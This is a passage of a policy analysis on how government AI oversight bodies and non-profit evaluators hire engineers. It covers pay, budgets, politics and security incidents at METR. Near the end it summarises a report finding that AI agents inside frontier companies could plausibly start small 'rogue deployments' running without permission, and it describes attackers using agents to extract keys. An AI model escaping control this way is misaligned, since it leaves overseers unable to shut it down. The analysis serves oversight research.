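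However, the same arrangement would be hard to use at an AI oversight body. LawAI's list of early partners includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. An engineer with shares in OpenAI would have a direct financial interest in the results of a test on an OpenAI model, and federal conflict-of-interest rules could bar the engineer from working on that test. The arrangement is much better suited to staff lent by a bank or a retailer. Only three or four managers were joining as of May.

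LawAI also noted that Tech Force's listed project types did not include evaluating AI models, though such work would fit its aims. An oversight body could use a few Tech Force recruits to maintain test software, but it would still need senior engineers to supervise them. One person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the experience and skills usual at GS-14.

### Britain's Government Digital Service

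Britain started earlier than the United States, which partly copied its model. The Government Digital Service (GDS) began in 2011 in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Its first head, Mike Bracken, came from *The Guardian*, and it hired designers and engineers from the media and technology industries. In 2012 GDS launched GOV.UK, which replaced two large government websites and later absorbed those of hundreds of departments and agencies.

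GDS had more power than USDS. Departments needed its approval for large digital projects, so its engineers could stop a bad project instead of just offering advice. That power depended on political support. Francis Maude, the minister who had backed GDS, left his post in 2015, and Bracken and several senior colleagues resigned within months. Ministers later moved some of the unit's responsibilities elsewhere. But GDS kept running GOV.UK, and in January 2025 a new Labour government enlarged it by merging it with other digital teams inside DSIT, the science and technology department.

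Most of the British government's digital staff are permanent civil servants. To compete for them, the government wrote a framework that defines each digital job and the skills it requires at each level. Departments that adopt the associated pay arrangements can pay an allowance on top of salary to specialists who demonstrate those skills. Becoming a manager is often the only way to earn more in a civil service, but the allowance lets engineers get a raise while staying in technical work. UK AISI's technical allowance works on the same principle but is larger.

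The framework has not solved the recruitment problem. The government's *State of Digital Government Review*, published in January 2025, attributed a heavy reliance on outside suppliers to uncompetitive pay and limits on the number of civil servants. About half the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Contractors cost about three times as much as permanent staff.

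This last figure suggests that low salaries can cost a department more than they save. If a permanent engineer costs £80,000 a year, a contractor doing the same work costs about £240,000. The department could spend 50% more on the permanent engineer, or £120,000, and still save about £120,000 a year by not using the contractor. A department at its headcount limit cannot make this saving, even if it has the money, because permanent staff count towards the limit and contractors do not.

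In Britain, GDS attracted capable people, but the wider civil service failed to fill about half the digital jobs it advertised. UK AISI is much more like early GDS than an ordinary department, because it is small and well known and has an unusual task. Its success in recruiting would therefore be a poor guide to how well a larger regulator could hire.

### Singapore's GovTech

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, offers permanent careers and aims to pay market rates. The government created it in 2016 by splitting an older technology agency in two. Its engineers write much of the government's software themselves, including Singpass, the national digital identity, and TraceTogether, the contact-tracing app that Singapore introduced in March 2020. GovTech employs more than 3,000 people, over ten times as many as USDS had at its largest.

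Singapore's policy is that public salaries should keep pace with private pay for comparable work but not lead it. This applies across the public service, so GovTech does not have to argue that engineers are a special case. The policy does not promise to match every company, however, and GovTech competes for staff in Singapore with large American technology firms, whose share grants can be worth far more than a public salary.

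Singapore differs from the United States in ways that matter as much to GovTech's size as its pay does. The same party has governed since 1959, so an engineer who joins GovTech has little reason to fear that the next government will close it. Singapore is also one city, so nobody has to move across a continent to take the job. GovTech is proof that a government can employ thousands of engineers at close to market pay, but we can't tell from its example how many would have joined for less.

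### The US cyber agency

CISA, which Congress created in 2018, is a permanent agency that helps defend government networks and has far more staff than any of the American units above. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that its duties have recently grown to include building a classified system for judging which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny. This makes its staffing directly relevant to AI oversight.

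CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. The latest reported total is 2,389, a fall of 28 percent, and its acting director told Congress in March 2026 that staffing had declined further. The cuts had a political origin. In 2020 Trump dismissed the agency's first director, Christopher Krebs, who had publicly rejected claims that the presidential election was stolen. According to a source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), the president still associated CISA with Krebs.

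Most of the people who left did so voluntarily. Geller (2025), in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, reports a mixture of buyouts, early retirements and layoffs, with more than 600 of the roughly 1,000 departures coming in a single round under a departmental "transition" programme. A buyout is worth most to an employee who can quickly find another job, because that person collects both the payment and a new salary. If the sorting model is right, buyouts should therefore remove the most employable engineers first. CISA did lose members of its red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses, but their departure is not evidence for this prediction because they were dismissed during their trial period.

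By November 2025 about 40 percent of posts in CISA's key mission areas were vacant, according to a staff memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive. The acting director at the time wrote that the agency had to hire highly qualified people by the end of September 2026, and he offered exceptions to the office attendance rule for employees with deep technical expertise. A month later CISA announced the end of its retention payments, which meant a pay cut for many of its specialists.

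Doubleday reports in *CISA eyes plan for more than 300 new hires* that CISA's parent department approved a list of 329 "mission critical" hires in March 2026. CISA expected to make about 180 tentative offers in June. In September, three weeks before the memo's deadline, about 250 recruits were still waiting for clearance and a start date. If all 329 arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will have recovered a little over a third of the posts it lost.

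The administration's plans for the size of CISA also conflict. The homeland security secretary plans to hire about 600 people over 12 months or longer, starting after the Senate confirms a new director. But the White House's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 positions, according to MeriTalk. Carrying out both plans would leave about 2,100 employees, fewer than before the rebuilding began, unless many of the eliminated positions were already empty. An engineer with a tentative offer from CISA could reasonably wonder whether the job would last.

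CISA has had no confirmed director for almost two years. The latest nominee, Michael LoSapio, is chief information security officer at the data company Palantir. *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports that at his hearing on 19 November he promised senators an analysis of the gaps the cuts had left. A Democratic and a Republican senator then planned to delay his confirmation, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA has managed to recruit under an acting director, but the secretary's larger plan may have to wait for a confirmed one.

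In August 2026 Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to study how the cuts had affected CISA's work. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that GAO was still deciding whether to do so. Besides headcount, the auditors would need to know which skills the agency lost, how long each post stayed empty and whether contractors filled in. Many contractors also stopped working for CISA when the government abruptly cancelled their contracts, which may have made the loss worse.

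### What a sense of mission can and cannot replace

USDS is the best evidence that interesting public work can make up for low pay. It recruited about 70 people a year, while an oversight body with fifty posts and two-year terms would need 25. Those 70 included designers, product managers and purchasing experts, but even if only half were engineers, USDS recruited about 35 engineers a year, more than such a body would need.

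The fixed term probably helped recruitment. Someone who gives up $200,000 a year loses $400,000 over two years and $2 million over ten. An engineer with savings may accept the smaller loss for the adventure, or for experience that a later employer will value, but refuse a career at the same pay. The many two-year recruits are therefore evidence that people will take a large pay cut for two years, but not that the same people would have stayed for ten.

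When terms are short, the employer has to hire more often and loses more working time to training. The example below assumes fifty posts and that each recruit needs six months to learn the systems. The last column adds a six-month gap before each replacement starts, which is about how long a slow security clearance can take.

| Length of term | Recruits a year, no gaps | Fully trained staff, no gaps | Fully trained staff, six-month gaps |
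|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 25 | 17 |
| 2 years | 25 | 38 | 30 |
| 4 years | 12–13 | 44 | 39 |

The body pays for 50 posts, but with two-year terms and slow clearances it has 30 engineers at any time who know its systems. Moving to four-year terms adds nine such engineers, and starting each replacement's clearance six months earlier adds eight. Neither change requires higher salaries, although some engineers who would accept a two-year term would turn down a four-year one.

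Fixed terms are a bigger problem for reliability work than for most of what USDS did. A team can repair a benefits website and leave it with the agency, but a platform for testing AI models needs maintenance for as long as the tests continue, and the person who built it usually knows of undocumented faults. An oversight body could hire engineers on fixed terms for new projects and give permanent posts to those who run the platform.

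Political shocks did much more damage than ordinary turnover. But the American losses of 2025 are weaker evidence than four independent cases would be, because USDS, 18F, the Defense Digital Service and CISA were all damaged under the same administration within a few months. In the ten years before, through Obama's second term, Trump's first and Biden's, USDS kept recruiting and grew to its largest size, so an engineer considering a two-year term there in 2017 would have been right to expect to finish it.

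The shock may still have a lasting effect on recruitment. A former USDS employee told Scripps News that it had set the digital service movement back at least ten years. NOTUS describes an award-winning employee of the National Endowment for the Humanities who lost her job in the 2025 cuts. When the agency invited her to an interview a year later, she did not take the job. However, 25,000 people expressed interest in Tech Force in the same year as the cuts. Most were probably early in their careers, with less to lose than a senior engineer who would have to leave a secure job.

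All these histories also come from a biased sample. Journalists write about units that rescue a national website or end dramatically, and rarely about a ministry that gave up after filling only some of its engineering jobs. They interview people who accepted the pay cut, so the many who refused it are missing. Famous units also attract applicants through their fame, which a new oversight body cannot count on. The British figure for unfilled jobs helps correct the bias because it includes departments that journalists rarely cover.

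A statute can make an agency hard to abolish, but it does not oblige a government to keep the posts filled. CISA exists by act of Congress and still lost more than a quarter of its staff. GDS has survived several changes of government without a law of its own. Running GOV.UK probably helped GDS more than a statute would have, because every department and most of the public used it, and any minister who closed GDS would have had to find someone else to keep the site online.

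## Hiring records of three AI oversight bodies

UK AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, though its top salary is less than half of what Anthropic offers senior reliability engineers in London. CAISSI can pay slightly more than UK AISI, but it has money for only a few dozen people and lost two directors between April and July 2026. The EU AI Office had filled nearly 90% of its planned posts by late 2025, but outside experts want the unit that examines AI models to have many more staff.

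### UK AISI

UK AISI began in 2023 as a small government taskforce and now reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. The technical staff include researchers as well as engineers, so UK AISI must have fewer reliability and security engineers than that, perhaps far fewer.

A headcount also doesn't show turnover. If a fifth of the technical staff left each year, UK AISI would need 20 recruits a year just to stay the same size. UK AISI gives no departure rate with its headcount. Its advertisements for security and software engineers in the summer of 2026 show that it was still recruiting, but it could have been expanding, replacing people who had left or readvertising posts it had failed to fill.

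UK AISI has enough money to employ more engineers. At the top of its pay scale, an engineer costs about £188,000 a year: the £145,000 salary, about £22,000 in pension contributions and £21,000 in payroll tax. Even if all 100 technical staff were at that level, they would cost £18.8 million, or 28 percent of the budget. The rest has to cover policy staff, computing and research grants, but UK AISI could still afford to pay ten senior engineers an extra £100,000 each. This would cost about £1.15 million with payroll tax, less than 2 percent of the budget. The government's reluctance to pay civil servants so much is a more likely obstacle than a shortage of funds.

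UK AISI is exempt from the standard digital pay framework, which has probably helped it avoid the trouble the wider civil service has filling digital jobs. But it might have recruited better than most departments even on standard pay.

Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Engineers may join to work with these leaders, who know what good work looks like at a frontier AI company, so they probably help with recruitment. Their knowledge matters when hiring reliability engineers, whose skill is hard for outsiders to judge.

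UK AISI also lets technical staff test leading models before release and gives them priority access to a British public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Such access is hard to find outside a frontier AI company. Researchers who leave universities for AI companies may do so partly for computing power, so UK AISI can compete for some of them without matching company salaries. These benefits probably matter less to reliability engineers, who could run large systems at any cloud company.

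UK AISI can award more than £15 million in research grants, so some of the people it cannot hire still work for it indirectly. A grant can pay a university team to study how to contain AI agents. Grants are much less useful for repairing an evaluation that fails overnight, because the engineer who repairs it needs access to UK AISI's own systems.

UK AISI describes itself as "like a startup in the government". CAISI used almost the same words in its recruitment call, so the phrase explains little about UK AISI's success.

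### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News reports that this is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. That is about right, since UK AISI's £66 million is $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

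CAISSI's $10 million budget gives a rough idea of its headcount. If the average employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits, the budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing, travel or outside specialists. If those take a quarter of the money, the rest pays for 30. NIST could cover some salaries from its other funds, and guest researchers may not be on the payroll at all, so more people than this could be working at CAISSI. If the budget stays at $10 million and the cost of an employee rises 3 percent a year, the money that paid for 40 people in the first year will pay for fewer than 38 in the third.

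President Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025. They included researching AI security, testing for dangerous capabilities, studying foreign AI and helping with voluntary standards. CAISI had only 34 employees, or two per task. NIST invited software engineers, AI researchers, and cyber and biology experts to register their interest in working in San Francisco or Washington. Nine months later, all six of CAISI's teams had stopped hiring. The timing may make the problem look worse than it was, since the US government's financial year ends on 30 September and agencies have often committed most of their money by then.

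CAISI's application rules also differed from a company's. For an AI research scientist post, NIST told applicants that reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé. To get credit for their experience, applicants also had to list the months and hours they had worked in each job. An engineer with 15 years at technology companies could easily send a résumé that didn't follow these rules and fail the first check. NIST warned applicants clearly, but it would lose fewer good candidates if staff could ask for missing details.

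Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts are hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to bring in talented people for tours of duty, which he said would take more resources. A larger budget would let CAISI create more posts and buy more computing, but it would not raise the federal pay cap.

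The House of Representatives is considering a bill, H.R. 9363, that would put the centre into law. Its science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs far more. Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending laws, and could provide less than the authorised amount.

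The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. If the limit stays and proves too low, the centre could not hire more of these experts even if Congress doubled its budget.

In July the full House had still not voted on the bill. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. The centre has operated without a law of its own since its creation, so it would not close if the bill failed. But an engineer considering a job there would have less reason to expect it to last, and CISA's experience suggests that even a law gives only partial protection.

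### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Trump administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he was still being onboarded when the department chose someone else, and the only reason the article quotes is a wish to move in a different direction. Both accounts could be true, since new federal employees often spend their first days on paperwork.

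The explanation about Anthropic is plausible because the administration was in open conflict with the company. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to loosen safeguards on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Whatever the reason for Burns's departure, the pay gap had not stopped him from taking a government job at CAISI after working for two of the best-paying employers in the field.

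The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and was already advising the deputy commerce secretary. Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official said his appointment was interim from the start. If so, his departure is weaker evidence of turmoil than the short tenure suggests, but the department had also appointed no long-term director after removing Burns.

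Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head of CAISI. A department spokesperson said he would "continue to oversee" CAISI, which had always been part of NIST (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none sixteen weeks later, in November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, and an acting head usually finds it hard to promise a recruit what the job will involve in two years.

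Control of CAISSI has also been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

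Three senior officials are a large loss for a body of 30 or 40 people if they stop supervising tests, though they might continue to do so from the White House. Some people quoted by ABC News expect the closer connection to bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. An engineer might reasonably hesitate to join in either case. By October, the people with some say over CAISSI's work included the commerce secretary, the head of NIST, Kratsios, Cairncross and a newly named AI czar.

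### What CAISSI still publishes

In June 2026 administration officials, including Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says the pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government.

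The order, signed on 2 June, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the order left it with less control over the most sensitive subject it tests.

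Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that published tests help other researchers, and that CAISI had shown American businesses the security weaknesses in Chinese models.

NIST lists several publications from after the June instruction, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so ABC News's later report that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, six days after the model's release and three days after Fall resigned. The two institutes tested the model jointly, partly with a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into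 a working attack. CAISI evidently still had people who could set up and run a difficult test quickly, though the British staff may have done much of the work.

The instruction may apply only to American models or to those that companies have not yet released. NIST's list is not enough to determine this, because the main model assessments CAISI published in the nine months before June also covered Chinese models from DeepSeek. If CAISI was already sharing its test results for American models mostly with companies and officials, the pause changed less than the headlines suggested.

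CAISSI has also continued to write guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies and evaluators whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do. Several are work for reliability and security engineers, such as checking that monitoring systems are secure and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. UK AISI spent about nine weeks on similar work after its July incident. The guidance is poor evidence that CAISSI has such engineers, because NSA and CISA, which co-wrote it, employ many of them. A draft on measuring "uplift" (how much better people perform a task with AI help) came out in November, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on it.

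The centre's unpublished testing may also have mattered. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of concerns about their hacking ability, and it lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic said CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Only the company has described that judgement publicly, and it had an interest in the result. If the account is right, a very small team was doing technical work relevant to a major government decision while its reports were on hold and its leadership was temporary.

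A limit on publishing could still make recruitment harder. Researchers often want public credit for their work, and a CAISSI scientist who cannot publish loses some of the reputation that would help them find their next job. Reliability engineers lose less, since few build their careers on published papers.

### The EU AI Office and national authorities

The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140, but the 125 include lawyers, policy officers, economists and administrators. The Commission created the office partly by reorganising a department that already worked on AI, so many of the staff were already Commission employees.

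The office's safety unit has the main responsibility for judging whether the most capable general-purpose models pose serious risks. Outside experts have proposed 100 staff for this unit alone, which is four-fifths of the whole office's headcount in late 2025. Filling the 15 missing posts would leave the unit far short of that number unless the office also moved many people from other work. But the experts' figure is a judgement about need, so the office could fall short of it even with every post filled.

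Recruitment to the Commission is slow. To become a permanent official, a candidate normally has to pass a competition open to applicants from every member state. Those who pass join a reserve list, from which departments choose people to interview, so they may wait a long time for a job or never get one. The AI Office can hire contract agents faster, but it usually has to replace them when their fixed terms end.

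The staff rules also call for recruitment "on the broadest possible geographical basis" from among EU citizens. This puts pressure on managers to avoid hiring too many people from a few countries, although the rules do not reserve posts for particular nationalities. The pressure may hardly matter in a large department, but it could count against the best applicant for a team of ten specialists if three of them are already from the same country. The citizenship requirement probably has a greater effect. Most frontier AI companies are based in the United States, and Google DeepMind is based in London, so a large share of the engineers with the most relevant experience are American or British. The AI Office can normally recruit only EU citizens from those companies.

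The office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The count of 125 predates them, so it is unclear whether the office has grown to match its new duties. Before August, companies could treat a request for information as part of a discussion, but a false answer can now lead to a fine. The AI Act lets the office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This could let it employ fewer testers, but it would still need staff who can choose those experts and check their work.

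The Act also requires each EU country to set up its own supervision. Germany has planned about 100 posts, with the central role going to its Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy. National authorities mainly supervise AI products and their uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Office keeps its work on general-purpose models, so national authorities need more people who can inspect a product's records and fewer who can contain a dangerous agent.

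They may nonetheless compete with the AI Office for staff. If all 27 EU countries planned as many posts per person as Germany, which plans 100, there would be about 540 across the EU. Even if only one in five were for an engineer, that would be 108 engineers, more than the entire staff the experts proposed for the safety unit. A German engineer could do related work without moving to Brussels. But Germany's 100 posts are only planned, and governments usually take a long time to fill new posts after announcing them.

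### The three bodies compared

The table compares the three bodies on each part of staffing capacity.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for posts | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | Goal of 140 posts |
| Staff | More than 100 technical | Probably 30–40 in all, judging by its budget | About 125 of all kinds, late 2025 |
| Who can apply | Potentially any nationality; sponsors clearance | US citizens; some posts need top-secret clearance in advance | Normally EU citizens |
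| Special hiring rules | Exempt from standard digital pay framework | Direct-hire authority for some posts | Can use fixed-term contract agents |
| Leadership and retention | Interim director; departure rate unclear | Acting director; staff departures, number unclear | Fixed terms for many specialists; departure rate unclear |
| Access to models | Before release, through company goodwill | Before release, through voluntary agreements | Can require access |
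| Authority | Cannot compel companies | Cannot compel companies; some public reports paused | Can demand documents and impose fines |

In the staff row, UK AISI's 100 includes only technical staff, whereas the EU AI Office's 125 includes all staff, so the EU office does not necessarily have more people to test models. Assuming 40 percent of the EU office's staff are technical, it would have 50 technical staff, half as many as UK AISI.

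The EU AI Office may have too few engineers to make full use of its legal powers, while UK AISI has the engineers but lacks those powers.

### Pay, money, hiring rules and politics

CAISSI has the highest maximum salary of the three bodies, so it should be the largest if pay decided how many people a body could hire. Comparing each body's top salary with what a frontier AI company pays nearby may be a fairer test. UK AISI's £145,000 is 37 percent of the top of Anthropic's range for a reliability engineer in London. CAISSI's $197,200 is 41 percent of the top of the range for a similar Anthropic post in the United States. The EU AI Office's top salary is about 26 percent of the usual maximum for senior technical staff at AI companies' European offices. The company figures exclude shares.

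Pay is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between UK AISI and CAISSI. It may well be part of why the EU AI Office has trouble hiring specialists. It could also affect which engineers join each body, even where it does not determine how many. For example, UK AISI might have 100 good technical staff and still lack the five best security engineers in London.

Money for posts explains much more of the difference. UK AISI has more than eight times CAISSI's budget and perhaps three times its staff, which leaves a lot for grants and computing. CAISSI could not employ 100 technical staff on $10 million, whatever its hiring rules, because even at $100,000 a year each, including benefits, they would take the whole budget. Money explains less about the EU AI Office. If it had funding for all 140 posts, something else was delaying the last 15, though any growing organisation has some unfilled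 posts.

Hiring rules have probably mattered too, mainly by limiting who can apply. CAISI had direct-hire authority but did not grow large. Because CAISI accepts only US citizens, UK AISI may have a wider choice of candidates despite being in a much smaller country.

Little documented evidence shows that conflict-of-interest rules on company shares have kept people out of these three bodies. Such rules could do so, especially when a candidate cannot sell shares in an unlisted company. Burns is the closest known case, since he had worked for two of the companies CAISI tests, but Straight Arrow's account concerns his ties to Anthropic and does not mention shares. An administration that distrusts a particular company could have removed him even if he had owned none. At UK AISI, people who had worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached senior posts, so having worked at such a company does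 not disqualify a candidate there.

Politics is the best explanation for the loss of Burns, and it also explains the pause in publications and the uncertainty over who runs CAISSI. Its effect on ordinary staff is harder to judge. ABC News reports that people have left, but without knowing when they left and where they went, we cannot tell whether they objected to the changes, took better-paid jobs or reached the end of a fixed contract.

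Closeness to political leaders can help an oversight body. UK AISI is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. It lists backing from the prime minister's office among its advantages, and some people hope the White House will help CAISI in the same way. The British government has used its influence to get UK AISI money, computing and exemptions. So far the White House has taken more control of CAISI without increasing its budget to match. UK AISI's closeness to the prime minister could still hurt it if a later one has different priorities, as happened to GDS when the minister who supported it left office.

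The lack of a permanent director does not explain much by itself either. UK AISI also has an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But he works with an established group of senior scientists, and there is no sign that the institute has lost control of its own work.

### Five causes and three cases

A simple equation makes it clear why these records cannot measure how much each cause matters:

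staff = a + b₁ × pay + b₂ × money + b₃ × hiring rules + b₄ × conflict rules + b₅ × politics

Each b is the effect of one cause, and a is the number of staff a body would have if all five causes were at zero. That makes six unknowns, but the three bodies provide only three equations, so infinitely many combinations would fit, including one where money accounts for nearly all the differences in staffing and another where politics does. Keeping only pay and money wouldn't help, because three equations with three unknowns would normally give a perfect fit even if neither cause had any effect.

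Comparing more bodies would help separate the causes of good recruitment only if those causes varied independently. The British government gave UK AISI generous funding, pay exemptions and political support together. Part of UK AISI's budget may also be a result of its good recruitment, because a body that recruits well does useful work, which makes ministers more willing to fund it.

UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff at well under half of Anthropic's top London salaries. A government can therefore build a serious AI testing team without matching company salaries, at least one of this size in London. It may still have to match them to build a team of senior security engineers, since nobody has published how many of them UK AISI has or how long they stay.

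CAISSI shows that relatively high public pay and a faster hiring procedure are not enough. Burns's case shows that even a candidate's willingness to take the job can be irrelevant. CAISSI has never had the money to try hiring 100 technical staff, so its record does not prove that it could do so with UK AISI's budget.

The EU AI Office's experience shows that a body can have strong legal powers without getting the staff to use them. The AI Act became law in 2024, two years before the enforcement powers began, so the Commission knew well in advance what the office would have to do. It still set a goal of 140 people for all the office's work and had not reached it by late 2025. The case is much weaker evidence on whether higher pay would have helped, because the Commission has not offered engineers a separate pay scale.

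Changes within one body over time would be more informative than comparisons between countries. CAISSI's budget did not change for three years, and its maximum salary rose by only $2,000 between December 2025 and February 2026, so neither can easily explain a sudden rise in departures during 2026, if there was one. Better offers from AI companies or the political changes could explain it. Exit dates and destinations would help to distinguish these causes. Steady departures to AI companies all year would suggest pay, while a cluster of resignations after the removal of Burns in April or the publishing pause in June would suggest politics.

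Congress could test what limits CAISSI's hiring by funding the House bill. Suppose CAISSI's budget rises to $20 million while its pay cap and reporting lines stay the same. If it fills 30 new technical posts within a year, lack of funding was the main obstacle. If the posts are still empty after a year of open recruitment, the obstacle must be pay, citizenship and clearance rules, or distrust of its political position. Records of why candidates refused offers would be the best way to find out which.

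## Safety non-profits, outside evaluators and AI companies' own teams

Non-profit evaluators can pay engineers much more than CAISI can. Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic with almost as much access as Anthropic's own employees. But few people do this work. Six AI and technology companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and METR is probably too small to send a team of six to each. The companies also employ the engineers who guard model weights, so an engineer who joins one of them may still be doing safety work.

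### How many people work on safety outside government

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them technical. He listed organisations that work on AI safety and added up their estimated headcounts. The figure is more than a year old, and it probably misses most security engineers at AI companies, whose teams seldom have "safety" in their name.

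In November 2026 METR listed at least 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website, besides its leaders and policy staff. The technical staff all have that same title, so the list does not show who builds systems and who designs experiments.

In June 2026, METR advertised for an infrastructure engineer to manage its cloud services and run Inspect, the open-source evaluation software that UK AISI created. The job is reliability engineering, though the title doesn't use the term, and it required at least eight years of experience with cloud systems. METR has also advertised for a security chief to take over work that was spread across teams, including some work that nobody was responsible for. A third advertisement, *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, offered $328,000 to $579,000, well above the range for METR's research engineers.

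Three posts of this kind against 25 named technical staff suggest that a little over a tenth of METR's technical work is reliability or security engineering. If the same share applied to the 600 technical workers in McAleese's estimate, the field would have about 65 such engineers. This is a very rough guess, because METR runs larger evaluations than most safety groups and may need more of these engineers.

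METR does not seem to be short of money. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If each employee costs $500,000 a year with benefits and overheads, that would pay for about 47 people for three years. By comparison, CAISSI gets $10 million a year.

Governments can already use some of this capacity. UK AISI helps fund METR, and the EU AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. The EU AI Office thus gets help from engineers it could not hire on its own pay scale, but probably little of their time, because the contract supplies only a small part of METR's income.

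### What happens when an evaluator is short of security staff

METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026, before it had a full-time security engineer. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. AI had written much of the software, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its access key to a company's models.

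Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run about $600,000 worth of model time, according to METR (2026). Nobody noticed at first, partly because METR's evaluations use so much computing that heavy traffic and odd error messages looked normal. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill and the key had no spending limit. Better usage monitoring, which is ordinary reliability work, would have caught the theft much sooner.

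In May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. At about the same time, METR had by mistake left a flaw in its public viewer for evaluation transcripts that could have let an intruder read unpublished data, including some from models that were not public. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the hackers never discovered it.

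METR concluded that nobody had reached sensitive information in either case. It has since hired a security lead and bought more help from an outside consultancy, and it plans to hire a full-time security engineer. A consultant can test defences or investigate a break-in, but somebody on the staff has to know when a researcher puts a server on the public internet. An evaluator with 25 technical staff holds some of the same secrets as a company with thousands of employees, so it needs a few very good security engineers.

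### Why guarding weights is safety work

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) shaped much of the later discussion of how to protect models. It identified 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a software flaw. It also defined five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Without such protection, a thief could undo the developer's other safety measures.

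The engineers also have to contain the models themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. How soon that happens depends partly on the access controls and monitoring that security engineers build.

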